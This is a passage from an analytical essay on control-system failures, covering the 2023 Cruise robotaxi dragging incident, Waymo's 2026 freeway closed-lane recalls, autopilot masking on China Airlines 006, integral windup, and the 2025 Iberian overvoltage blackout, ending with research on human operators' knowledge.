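At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who had stopped in a crosswalk, and the impact threw her in front of an empty driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran her over, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise (2024) later released two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged them into a single timeline that counts seconds from the moment the taxi hit her.

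| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk, with the taxi at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane, with the taxi at about 13.5 mph and speeding up |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and that of the other car, a Nissan, are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software loses continuous track of her |
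| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi begins to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi's front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off again |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because she is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds put the software into a fallback mode that stops the car |
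| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent estimated that a driver needs 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to a person landing in the lane and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. That is at least 2.2 seconds, and only 0.78 were available. Exponent calculated, however, that the taxi would have avoided the collision if its software had sent a brake command the moment she landed. The software sent one about half a second later.

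The difference between the software and a person appears after the impact. To work out which part of the car had been hit, the software used the woman's tracked position just before the collision. By then she was so close that the car's body hid most of her from its laser scanners, which could detect only her raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

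The taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed put after a frontal collision, but for this side collision its rules required an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road. Cruise designed this manoeuvre to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, an industry term for a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the definition does not require the risk to be the lowest available. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the rule would have let it remain. But its digital map had mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software moved the car to look for a better place to stop.

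Exponent concluded that an alert and attentive driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". A little direct evidence supports this. Cruise contractors in Arizona connected to the car remotely within about five seconds, and according to a Cruise employee's interview notes, one of them saw the pedestrian on the hood and heard the bumps. This account is second-hand, because Quinn Emanuel could not interview the operators. One declined and the other did not answer. One of the taxi's cameras had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software never classified them as part of a person.

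Exponent called the false detection of a side impact the root cause of the second movement, and the map error a contributing factor. Both are failures of perception. The car would have stayed where it was if it had identified the correct point of impact, and probably also if its map had been correct.

But the rule itself was also questionable. After a collision the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as though it were a pedestrian. By that classification the taxi had just been in a side collision with a possible pedestrian, and it drove off a twentieth of a second after stopping. A driver who knew only that much would still get out and look. Pulling over sensibly clears the lane for other traffic, but the rule did not first require the software to locate the person it had hit. Koopman argues that before a car moves after a collision, its software should have established the position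 of everyone nearby, including anyone underneath, and that a brief wait for remote assistance is worth the blocked lane. He speculates that Cruise chose otherwise under pressure from publicity about stranded robotaxis blocking streets. Outsiders cannot tell what the designers weighed, because Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's description of the collision rules before releasing it.

An earlier moment in the timeline looks like a failure of the objective alone. While the woman was walking across the taxi's lane, the software tracked her correctly and correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane in time. The taxi gained 8 mph during those 2.6 seconds. Koopman notes that California law tells drivers to exercise care and slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software seems to have had no penalty for gaining speed near someone whose next move was uncertain, though the details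 of how it planned its speed are not public.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began using freeways in November 2025. It reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and that its freeway incidents in 2026 led to no collisions or injuries. But the incidents show how a car can keep driving as usual in a place where that is wrong.

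On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones planned in advance. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, who rode in a Waymo with his fiancée that month, described a similar drive in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. He saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. He thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

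Waymo stopped its freeway service and recalled 3,871 cars in June. Because Waymo owns its whole fleet, the recall was a software update. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, but there were eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Three of the cars involved entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

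The next day a Waymo met a traffic break on a San Francisco freeway, where police cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The Waymo tried to get past and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too, as Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A human driver would see a row of patrol cars holding traffic back and know to stay behind them, although no sign or lane marking forbids passing.

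On 6 November Waymo limited where its cars could drive, but on 9 November three more entered closed lanes. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere. On 19 November it filed a second recall over cars entering closed lanes, covering 4,488 cars, and at the end of the month it still had no permanent fix.

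### Recognition or priorities

Waymo submitted *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on 17 June. In it, the company attributed the May events to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or a failure to recognize the construction zone. The first is a failure of the objective and the second a failure of perception. Waymo did not say which applied to which car, did not name the other hazards, and left the form's space for the cause empty. It was definite only about the six April events, in which it said the cars had not recognized the closure signs.

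The "and/or" may be evasive, but the two failures are also hard to separate when the software is unsure. Suppose it gives a probability p that the lane ahead is closed. Entering a closed lane carries a penalty C, and staying out carries a penalty H because there is a hazard in the car's present lane. A car that minimizes its expected penalty will enter whenever p × C < H, or p < H/C. If C is five times H, it enters at any probability below 20%. If C is a hundred times H, it enters only below 1%. With p at 10%, a car with the first ratio enters the lane and a car with the second stays out, although both have the same view of the road.

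Better recognition would raise p and better priorities would raise C, so either could have kept the first car out. Waymo's 2 July version of NHTSA's Report 26E035 lists changes to both, including better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for them over other freeway hazards, and lower speed whenever a car may be in one. Because the update included all of these changes, we can't tell from its results which failure mattered more. The software's estimate of p as each car entered would help answer this, but the filings don't include those estimates. If p was near zero, changing the priorities would not have helped, whereas if it was near one, the cars recognized the closures and drove in anyway.

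An earlier Waymo recall separates the two much more clearly. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, a category that included school buses. The rule did no harm until a software release in August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The new method sometimes classified the waiting car as being in the bus's way, so the car moved off to stop obstructing it.

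The wrong prediction was a failure of perception. But the rule was also wrong to rank clearing the way above staying still for a bus with its lights flashing, and this had gone unnoticed because the old predictions rarely made the two conflict. A fault in an objective can stay hidden like this until a change elsewhere in the software exposes it. Waymo said it changed the ranking, so that a mistaken prediction should no longer be enough to send a car past a bus. The change does not seem to have ended the problem. By November 2026 NHTSA was investigating violations, most of which had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

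Public accounts of the November freeway incidents suggest a perception failure but don't establish it. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, drawing on the recall documents, reported in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* that the cars had failed to correctly recognize lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles. None of the accounts explains why one car drove onto the shoulder. Its software may have classified the patrol cars as ordinary slow traffic, or it may have identified them as police but had no rule against passing them.

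Waymo's other November recall concerned its software's memory. In May a car stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand, and crossing vehicles then hid him from its sensors. When the way ahead cleared, the car moved off without a signal from him and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not fully keep the officer's command in force while he was out of view. Koopman describes something similar in the Cruise taxi, which behaved as if it were "forgetting" a pedestrian who had been a few feet away two seconds earlier. In both cases the sensors registered the important fact, but the software did not retain it. People rarely make this mistake, since a driver who has just seen someone fall in front of a car knows she is there even when she is out of sight.

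### The case for ordinary engineering faults

The main argument against treating these failures as a special danger of automation is that each has a fairly obvious repair. MCAS could have compared the two angle-of-attack sensors and shut itself off when they disagreed. Cruise could have corrected its collision detector, and it did update its software and recall 950 cars. On this view, the 737 MAX crashes happened because one manufacturer skipped a standard precaution, and they have little to do with Wiener. The argument is strong for MCAS, which acted on false readings from a single sensor in both crashes.

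Dekker and Woods accept that standard methods existed, such as redundant sensors and software checks that flag suspicious input, and they explain why nobody used them. Boeing had kept MCAS out of the safety case, the body of argument and evidence that an aircraft is safe to fly, so no one had to show that its input was reliable. In 2015 one of Boeing's authorized representatives asked whether a single failed sensor could mislead MCAS, and the company's test pilots dismissed the concern. A warning light for disagreeing sensors did not work on about 80% of the fleet, and the Federal Aviation Administration learned this only after the first crash. The second sensor was missing because people had judged that MCAS could do no serious harm, and designers have to make that kind of judgement about every new system.

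Dekker and Woods also object to how engineers draw the boundary of a system. Boeing's engineers defined MCAS as the software alone, leaving out the sensor, the alerts and the pilots' means of intervening. This let many people claim that the automation had not failed, because it had computed the right output from the number it received. Exponent similarly reported no hardware or software faults that contributed to the Cruise taxi incident. Koopman takes this as a reason for engineers to look beyond faults at what he calls functional insufficiencies, where every part works as specified but the whole still cannot handle the situation, as with the rule that moved the taxi.

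The paper argues more broadly that mismatches between a controller's model and the world are inescapable, so repairing them one at a time will never be enough. It mentions infusion pumps, radiation treatment and financial trading as other fields where the same thing has happened, and cites research on hard limits to how robust such systems can be. This broader argument is less secure, because the paper examines only the two 737 MAX crashes in detail and doesn't estimate how often strong automation goes wrong or how often it prevents an accident. Even if the risk is inescapable, the paper doesn't show that it is large.

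Waymo's record offers some independent support. The company updated its software for construction zones in June but had eleven more incidents in the autumn, and its school bus update had a similar outcome. A defender of ordinary engineering could call these poor repairs of one weakness, which a better repair would remove, and the closed lanes in November look much like those in May. The traffic break and the hidden police officer better fit the reply of Dekker and Woods, because a competent driver handles both without special training and the software's developers had not covered either.

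They recommend that designers list automation that is wrong, strong and silent as a top-level failure in every risk analysis and test programme, alongside fires and engine failures, even if no one can predict which sensor or rule will cause it. They also recommend building in ways for people to see what the automation is doing and redirect it before they have to take over completely. Those features would have helped the Lion Air crew, who did not know that MCAS existed.

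Remote human oversight would have done less in San Francisco unless the software had also been made to wait. Cruise's remote operators, who were in another state, connected to the taxi quickly, within about five seconds of the impact, but the car had started moving after 1.83 seconds.

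## How holding one variable steady moves trouble elsewhere

Feedback moves the effect of a disturbance from the controlled variable to the manipulated variable. When scale builds up inside a chiller's condenser, the controller still delivers water at 7 °C, but the compressor uses more electricity to do it. The fault shows up in the compressor's power draw and not in the water temperature. This does no harm while the compressor has capacity to spare. It becomes dangerous if the compressor nears its limit and nobody is watching, or if the extra work disturbs a neighbouring controller whose response makes matters worse. Either can happen when every sensor is accurate and each objective looks reasonable by itself.

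### Ten quiet minutes

Suppose the output y of some process equals its input u minus a disturbance d:

y = u − d

The target is 0, so the error is e = d − u, where d is the disturbance and u is the input. The controller uses only integral action, with a gain of 10 per minute, so the input rises at a rate of 10 times the current error. The disturbance starts at 0 and grows by 1 a minute, and the input cannot exceed 10.

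The input must also rise by 1 a minute to keep up with the disturbance, which it does when the error is 0.1. The error therefore climbs to 0.1 in the first half minute and stays there.

| Minute | Disturbance | Input | Shortfall in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

The input reaches its limit just after the tenth minute, and the shortfall then grows by 1 every minute. Someone who watches only the output sees the same reading at minute 1 and at minute 10, when the loop is a few seconds from failing.

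Better tuning would give no extra warning. A gain of 100 would cut the error to 0.01, but the input would still hit its limit at about the same time, because that depends on the disturbance and the limit. The input, however, is an excellent gauge of the disturbance, since it trails the disturbance by only 0.1.

Taking over from such a controller is risky. If an operator switches it off at minute 9 and the input drops back to 0, the output falls 9 below target, although it was only 0.1 away a moment before. Leaving the controller on after the input reaches its limit causes a different problem if the software keeps adding up errors. By minute 15 the sum corresponds to an input of about 135, while the real input is still 10. If the disturbance then vanished, the output would stay 10 above target for another 75 seconds while the sum ran down. Engineers call this integral windup, and industrial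 controllers usually include logic to prevent it.

### An engine failure at 41,000 feet

On 19 February 1985 an autopilot reached the limit of its control in much the same way, according to flight recorder data in *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Flight 006 from Taipei to Los Angeles was cruising at 41,000 feet with 274 people on board when its rightmost engine failed to speed up with the others. About a minute and a half later the engine flamed out. The three remaining engines pushed unevenly, turning and rolling the aircraft to the right.

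Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but the 747's autopilot had no control over the rudder in cruise. It could only use the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that bank the aircraft. The pilots' control wheel turned as the autopilot moved them.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | about 20° left | 3° left |
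| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

In the 73 seconds before the wheel reached its limit, the bank hardly changed. Once the autopilot could turn the wheel no further, the aircraft rolled right, slowly at first and then fast. The captain was watching the falling airspeed, and at 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose more quickly. The aircraft rolled all the way over and fell more than 30,000 feet, much of it through cloud, before he regained control at about 9,500 feet. The forces reached 5 times gravity and broke off large parts of the tail. Two people were seriously injured, and nobody died.

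The autopilot also worsened the airspeed problem by holding the wings level with ailerons alone, which made the aircraft slip sideways and added drag. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot needed still more wheel to hold the same bank. So part of the engine failure's effect showed up as a loss of speed, which took up the captain's attention.

The Board named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, because the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". Over nearly three minutes the heading had drifted by only about 4°. Apart from the airspeed, the turning wheel was the only sign in the cockpit that the situation was getting worse, and pilots did not regularly scan the wheel. The Board thought that a captain flying by hand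 would probably have noticed, since he would have had to make the growing correction himself. Lisanne Bainbridge's paper "Ironies of Automation" had described this kind of masking two years before the accident.

Masking explains only part of the accident. After 10:13:58 the attitude indicator, beside the airspeed indicator, showed a growing bank to the right for more than 50 seconds. The first officer saw the bank and told the captain. The problem was visible by then, so the Board's finding of distraction fits better. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, and those crews restarted it at a lower altitude and continued.

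Boeing's training manual already included a remedy, telling pilots to trim the rudder until the control wheel is roughly centred if an engine fails with the autopilot on. The wheel's position shows how hard the autopilot is working, so centring it this way brings that effort close to zero before a pilot takes over.

### Ice and oxygen

American Eagle flight 4184 is a less clear example. On 31 October 1994 the aircraft, an ATR 72 turboprop, was circling on autopilot in freezing drizzle while it waited to land in Chicago. A ridge of ice formed on the wings behind the inflatable strips that break ice off the leading edge. The disturbed airflow pulled the ailerons over, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft rolled and crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board. US regulators later barred pilots from using the autopilot on this type of aircraft in severe icing, because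 it can mask changes that a pilot would feel through the controls. But investigators described the reversal of the aileron forces as sudden. If little force had built up beforehand, a pilot flying by hand might have had only a few seconds' more warning, or none.

Hospitals use similar control loops. Some ventilators for premature babies adjust the oxygen they deliver to keep the baby's blood oxygen saturation in a target range. If the lungs get worse, saturation may stay at 94% while the delivered oxygen rises from 21%, the level in ordinary air, to 60%. The decline can't be seen from saturation alone, but doctors can divide saturation by the fraction of oxygen delivered, and that ratio falls from about 448 (94/0.21) to 157 (94/0.60). A nurse who adjusts the oxygen by hand knows the baby is getting more because the nurse made the change.

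Studies of these devices commonly report how much of the time oxygen saturation stays in range. That measure cannot show whether automatic control delays anyone in recognizing failing lungs, since a device that hid the decline completely would score perfectly. It is reasonable to infer from how the loop works that these devices can mask the decline, but comparing how quickly staff responded with and without the device would provide stronger evidence.

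### Reactive power in Spain

In these cases the trouble stayed inside one loop until the loop ran out of room. On 28 April 2025 it passed from one controller to another, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power at 12:33 in the afternoon. More than 50 million people had no electricity, in some places for as long as 16 hours. An expert panel published its findings in March 2026, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the event as the first European blackout driven by overvoltage. (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's grid operators.)

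The voltage on a grid depends on reactive power. In an alternating-current system, coils and capacitors store energy and return it twice in every cycle. Reactive power, measured in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr), describes this exchange, which does no useful work but affects the voltage nearby. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that large amounts of reactive power cannot travel far without unacceptable voltage differences, so operators have to balance it locally.

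A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The amount it produces depends on its voltage and is fairly constant, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. A heavily loaded line therefore absorbs more than it produces, and a lightly loaded one produces more than it absorbs. Reducing the load on the lines tends to raise the voltage.

Conventional power stations adjust their reactive power to hold the voltage steady. Spain's wind and solar plants mostly did not, though they had the equipment for it. They ran at a fixed power factor, which ties the reactive power Q that a plant absorbs to the power P that it produces:

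Q = P × tan(arccos(pf))

A plant held at a power factor of 0.98 absorbs 0.203 MVAr of reactive power for every megawatt it generates. If its output halves, so does its absorption, whether the voltage is high or low. The plant's controller registers no error because the power factor still meets the specification.

Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates that they therefore absorbed about 100 MVAr less reactive power, assuming a power factor of 0.98, at which a plant absorbs 0.203 MVAr per MW. According to *Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025), slides from the US electricity research institute EPRI, most Spanish plants ran at power factors between 0.987 and 1.0. At 0.987 the same drop in output removes about 81 MVAr of absorption, and at 1.0 it removes none. But the first large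 group of plants to disconnect had been absorbing 165 MVAr while producing 355 MW, a power factor of about 0.91. The 100 MVAr estimate is therefore best read as rough.

### Calming the oscillations

The voltage was already higher than it might have been, because operators had spent the previous half hour dealing with oscillations in the grid. At 12:03 power and voltage across Iberia began to swing 0.63 times a second, which investigators traced to the controls of a plant connected through power electronics. At 12:19 a slower, well-known oscillation began, in which generators in Spain and Portugal swing against those in eastern Europe about 0.2 times a second. Large swings can split a grid, so operators have standard ways to damp them.

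They reconnected ten transmission lines, which tied the network together more firmly. But the same power then flowed through more lines, each carrying less, so the lines absorbed less reactive power. They cut exports to France, which also lightened the load on lines across Spain. They disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, because a higher voltage helps damp the swings. And they switched the direct-current link to France to a constant power setting. This did not directly affect the voltage, but it meant Spain would keep exporting the same amount even while losing power plants.

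The oscillations died down, and at 12:32 the voltage on the main grid was below 420 kV, within its limits. The operators had followed a procedure agreed on by the French and Spanish grid companies, and the Spanish company, Red Eléctrica, said afterwards that its operators had acted correctly. They had met their immediate target, but they had also left less room below the voltage limit and disconnected some of the equipment that could have brought the voltage down again.

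People with a wider view of the grid can also move a problem from one variable to another. The operators did so even though they could see voltages, flows and oscillations together, which no single plant's controller could. A second study by the same research institute, EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. Control room software typically reassesses the grid every 5 or 10 minutes, or when an event triggers it, so operators can switch again before it has assessed the last change. EPRI also argues that the operators treated the symptoms of the oscillations without resolving their cause, and asks why they did not start hydroelectric plants, which other grids often use for damping. Iberdrola and Endesa, the two Spanish electricity companies that paid for the review, had an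 interest in how much of the blame fell on the grid operator, but the count of switching actions comes from the public record.

### Eighty-four seconds

At 12:32:00 the voltage began to rise at many points. The 500 MW drop in output accounted for part of the rise. Smaller wind and solar plants totalling 208 MW also cut back or disconnected, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Rooftop solar systems tripped as well, and local networks drew more power from the main grid.

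At 12:32:57 overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power. If Albustami and Taha's estimate is about right, this instantly removed more absorption than the whole 500 MW reduction had in 48 seconds. The main-grid voltage at that point was 417.9 kV, well under Spain's 435 kV limit. The protection was responding to the voltage on the other side of the transformer, and the control room could see little sign of trouble there from its main-grid reading.

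Each trip then made the next more likely, because the disconnected plant stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines it had fed carried less current. Nineteen seconds later, plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnected, and another 928 MW disconnected in several provinces within two more seconds.

By 12:33:19 the loss of generation had pulled down the frequency, and Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding started as designed, disconnecting customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. But customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, and losing it left the lines even more lightly loaded, which pushed the voltage higher. Bialek notes that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout, so the shedding aggravated the collapse but was not decisive. The direct-current link kept sending power to France,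 as its setting required, until it disconnected at 12:33:24, and the collapse was complete.

Shunt reactors could have absorbed the excess reactive power. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and the rest was available. But operators switched the reactors by hand, and each decision took time. Albustami and Taha report the panel's findings that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds and that only automatic devices could have limited the voltage in that time. In France about half of the reactors connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

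### What the panel blamed

Many of these controllers met their own targets while the grid failed. The solar plants kept their ratio, the link to France kept its power constant, and the load shedding responded to the frequency. This doesn't fully explain the failure, because other parts of the system fell short of their own requirements. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's 472-page report, describes several large conventional generators that reached the required reactive output less than 75% of the time and faced no financial penalty for it. Some plants had overvoltage protection set below the permitted threshold, and some disconnected without the time delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

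ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) concludes that the blackout resulted from "a combination of many interacting factors", none of which would have caused the collapse alone. Besides those already mentioned, it points to Spain's unusually wide voltage range. The grid could run at up to 435 kV, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left a margin of 5 kV at most.

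Bialek puts more weight on institutions, arguing that Spain concentrated on building renewable plants and paid too little attention to how the grid would have to change around them. He compares Spain with Portugal, where wind and solar plants larger than 1 MW help control the voltage, and where no plant tripped until 12:33:18. This suggests that the plants' control mode matters, but it cannot explain all of the difference, because Portugal also keeps its main grid below 420 kV. According to Science Media Centre Spain, Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told a press briefing that the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy. The panel's simulations support him on voltage control, since larger reactive margins could have prevented the cascade. They also show that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Iberia in step with Europe.

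Overvoltage had already disconnected about 1 GW of Spanish generation in July 2021, when a fault separated Iberia from the rest of the European grid, according to EPRI's slides. EPRI's later review describes repeated breaches of voltage limits and frequent disconnections in the years before the blackout. In each disconnection, the protection worked as intended for one plant, which may be why these events did not look like warnings about the grid.

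### Alarms on effort

Feedback moves a disturbance into the manipulated variable, so that is the place to watch for it. In the example with the growing disturbance, an alarm set to sound when the output is 0.5 off target goes off at 10.5 minutes, after the controller has reached its limit. An alarm set at 70% of the input's range goes off at about 7.1 minutes, three minutes before the limit. The software can also estimate the time left before the limit by dividing the remaining range by the input's rate of increase. At minute 5 this gives 5.1 minutes, which is exact here because the disturbance grows steadily. If the disturbance sped up, there would be less time left than estimated.

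A fixed threshold on effort causes false alarms. A chiller may run at 90% of its capacity on every hot afternoon, and operators will soon ignore an alarm that sounds each time. An alarm works better if it compares the effort with what the conditions should require. If a chiller uses 15% more electricity than it did last year at the same load and outdoor temperature, something has deteriorated, even if it is running at only half its capacity. The comparison needs a model of normal operation, which can be wrong or out of date.

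On China Airlines 006, an alert triggered when the autopilot turned the wheel past 15° in level cruise would have sounded no later than 10:13:05, 38 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 105 seconds before the captain disconnected it. He might not have acted on it, since he was already overlooking a bank indicator next to the instrument he was reading. But an alert that named the autopilot might have drawn his attention away from the airspeed.

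The equivalent on a power grid is the reactive power that operators still have in reserve. On the morning of the blackout, only ten conventional power stations were providing automatic voltage control in Spain. That was fewer than usual, partly because of a fire at one plant, and the replacement did not connect in time. According to EPRI's review, the number of scheduled units was the lowest of 2025. The voltage at 12:32 looked acceptable, but operators had limited means of keeping it there, some of them manual. The panel recommends that grid operators make sure they have enough reactive margin and can see it in real time, and that reactors switch automatically.

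### Objectives for the whole grid

Seeing the margin does not help if plants keep reducing it, so the panel's main recommendation on voltage is that generators switch from fixed power factor mode to voltage control wherever possible. In voltage control, a plant absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises. In fixed power factor mode, a solar plant with a maximum output of 100 MW and a power factor of 0.987 absorbs about 16 MVAr at full output but only 8 MVAr at 50 MW, even if the voltage is climbing. Spanish rules have long required renewable plants to be able to absorb reactive power equal to 15% of their maximum output, so in voltage control the same plant could still absorb 15 MVAr at 50 MW when the grid needed it.

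The equipment was already in place, but the plants' objective had to change. Red Eléctrica began authorizing renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025, and further rules followed in 2026. The panel also recommends that Spain keep its main grid within the European range of 380 to 420 kV, that plants change their output more gradually, and that grid operators check protection settings. These recommendations are voluntary. Spain's competition regulator has opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large generating companies but had announced no results as of August 2026.

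Voltage control also has drawbacks. An inverter at full output has little or no capacity left for reactive power unless its owner has bought a larger one. More seriously, voltage control adds thousands of fast controllers that respond to the same grid and to each other. Bialek warns that engineers do not yet understand well how large numbers of inverters behave together. The first oscillation on the day of the blackout came from a plant's controls, so badly designed voltage control could bring back the oscillations that operators were treating at 12:03.

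Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026), in *The Race between Protection and Control*, start from the goal for the whole system, which is that no single event should set off a cascade. They work out how much fast reactive power operators must hold, and where. Their method uses the fact that an overvoltage relay, the device that disconnects a plant, usually does not act at once. When the voltage crosses its threshold a timer starts, and the plant disconnects only if the timer runs out before the voltage drops. Suppose an event raises the voltage at a relay by p, the margin below the threshold was h, and each MVAr of absorption lowers the voltage there by g. In the simplest case, where the voltage jumps and stays up, the reserve must exceed

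(p − h) / g

With made-up values of 0.03 for p, 0.02 for h and 0.0005 for g, all as fractions of the normal voltage, the reserve is 20 MVAr. But many relays stop the timer only when the voltage has fallen below the threshold by some margin. If the threshold is 1.10 and the timer resets at 98% of that, the voltage must fall a further 0.022. The reserve then rises to 64 MVAr because of a setting that most people in a control room would never see.

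Albustami and colleagues tested the method in simulations of four grids, one of which reproduces the Iberian mechanism. Without any response, the 108 simulated events that put at least one relay at risk led to 1,363 plant trips. With the calculated responses, no plant tripped during the two seconds they studied, if the relays reset at their threshold. The most effective reserve was usually the threatened plant's own reactive power, a capability that Spain's fixed power factor rule left unused.

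A reserve can prevent a relay from tripping only if it responds before the relay does. In the smallest grid, 48 MVAr from the plants protected every relay that waited 0.16 seconds. When the relays waited only 0.05 seconds, 300 MVAr from faster devices still left one unprotected. If a relay is quicker than the fastest control, operators have to act before the event, for instance by lowering the voltage or asking the plant's owner for a longer delay. Manually switched reactors take about 30 seconds in the model, which is far too slow to help.

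A simulation includes the voltage at every relay, but operators in a real control room often don't have it, because many relays measure it on the plant's side of the transformer. Albustami and colleagues find that a small error in that voltage can change the required reserve as much as the length of the relay's delay does. Grid operators need accurate relay settings and voltage readings from the plants' owners before they can use this reserve calculation.

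## What human operators weigh, and what they miss

Operators know things about a plant that controllers' objectives leave out. A building operator knows what the setpoints are for, and may also know that a laboratory upstairs would lose a month's work in one warm afternoon, that Sunday's marathon will keep the repair crew away, or that a pump has sounded rough since its last service. Operators don't mention much of this until something reminds them of it, and the facility managers who worked with Luo and colleagues recognized some violations only when they saw them. Operators also have a personal interest in the outcome, because building operators have to answer the complaints and pilots are on board the aircraft.

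Knowing more than the controller is not the same as deciding better, though, and the evidence on operators' decisions is mixed.

### Norbert's contrast

David Woods's *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (2002) gave the comparison its usual name, Norbert's contrast, after Norbert Wiener. Woods describes machines as "literal minded and disconnected from the world", while people are sensitive to context and "have a stake in outcomes". The contrast grew out of his work with Erik Hollnagel, begun in the early 1980s, on treating people and their machines as one system. Woods uses it to argue against what he calls the Substitution Myth, the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else unchanged. In practice, the people around the machine get different jobs, some of them harder.

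The contrast describes where people and computers start, and Woods adds that both fall back to those starting points without continued effort. Engineers can make a controller less literal-minded by adding sensors and rules, and a badly run control room can make its operators as literal-minded as the software. The contrast is therefore hard to refute, because any counterexample can be attributed to effort or the lack of it. It is more useful for deciding where to look for problems than for predicting who will decide better in a given case.

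### Watching a nuclear plant

Some of the best descriptions of operators' knowledge come from nuclear control rooms. For the paper *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, Emilie Roth, then a researcher at Westinghouse, and her colleagues observed operators at two Canadian plants, one with an older control room of hard-wired analog instruments and one with a newer control room. Readings changed all the time for harmless reasons, and the hard part was working out which changes meant something. This differs from the common view, which Roth noted, that normal operation is placid and monitoring it is mainly a test of staying alert. Operators at both plants had developed strategies for identifying the meaningful changes.

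*More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* describes about 88 hours the group later spent with eleven operators at a modern plant with more automation and more computer displays. These operators actively kept their workload within what they could handle. The computer-based control room also required them to know more about the interface.

A controller that compares a reading with a setpoint does nothing like this. But these studies are observational, so they cannot show how the plants would have run without the operators' strategies. They establish that the knowledge exists, but not how much it improves decisions.

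### Merchants who overruled the software

Measuring that improvement requires randomly choosing whether the person's decision or the machine's takes effect. This is difficult in a plant, where operators and software act on the same equipment at the same time. It is much easier in retail, where a company can follow the person in one store and the software in another. The experiments below are therefore business analogues, and their percentages are not estimates for control rooms.

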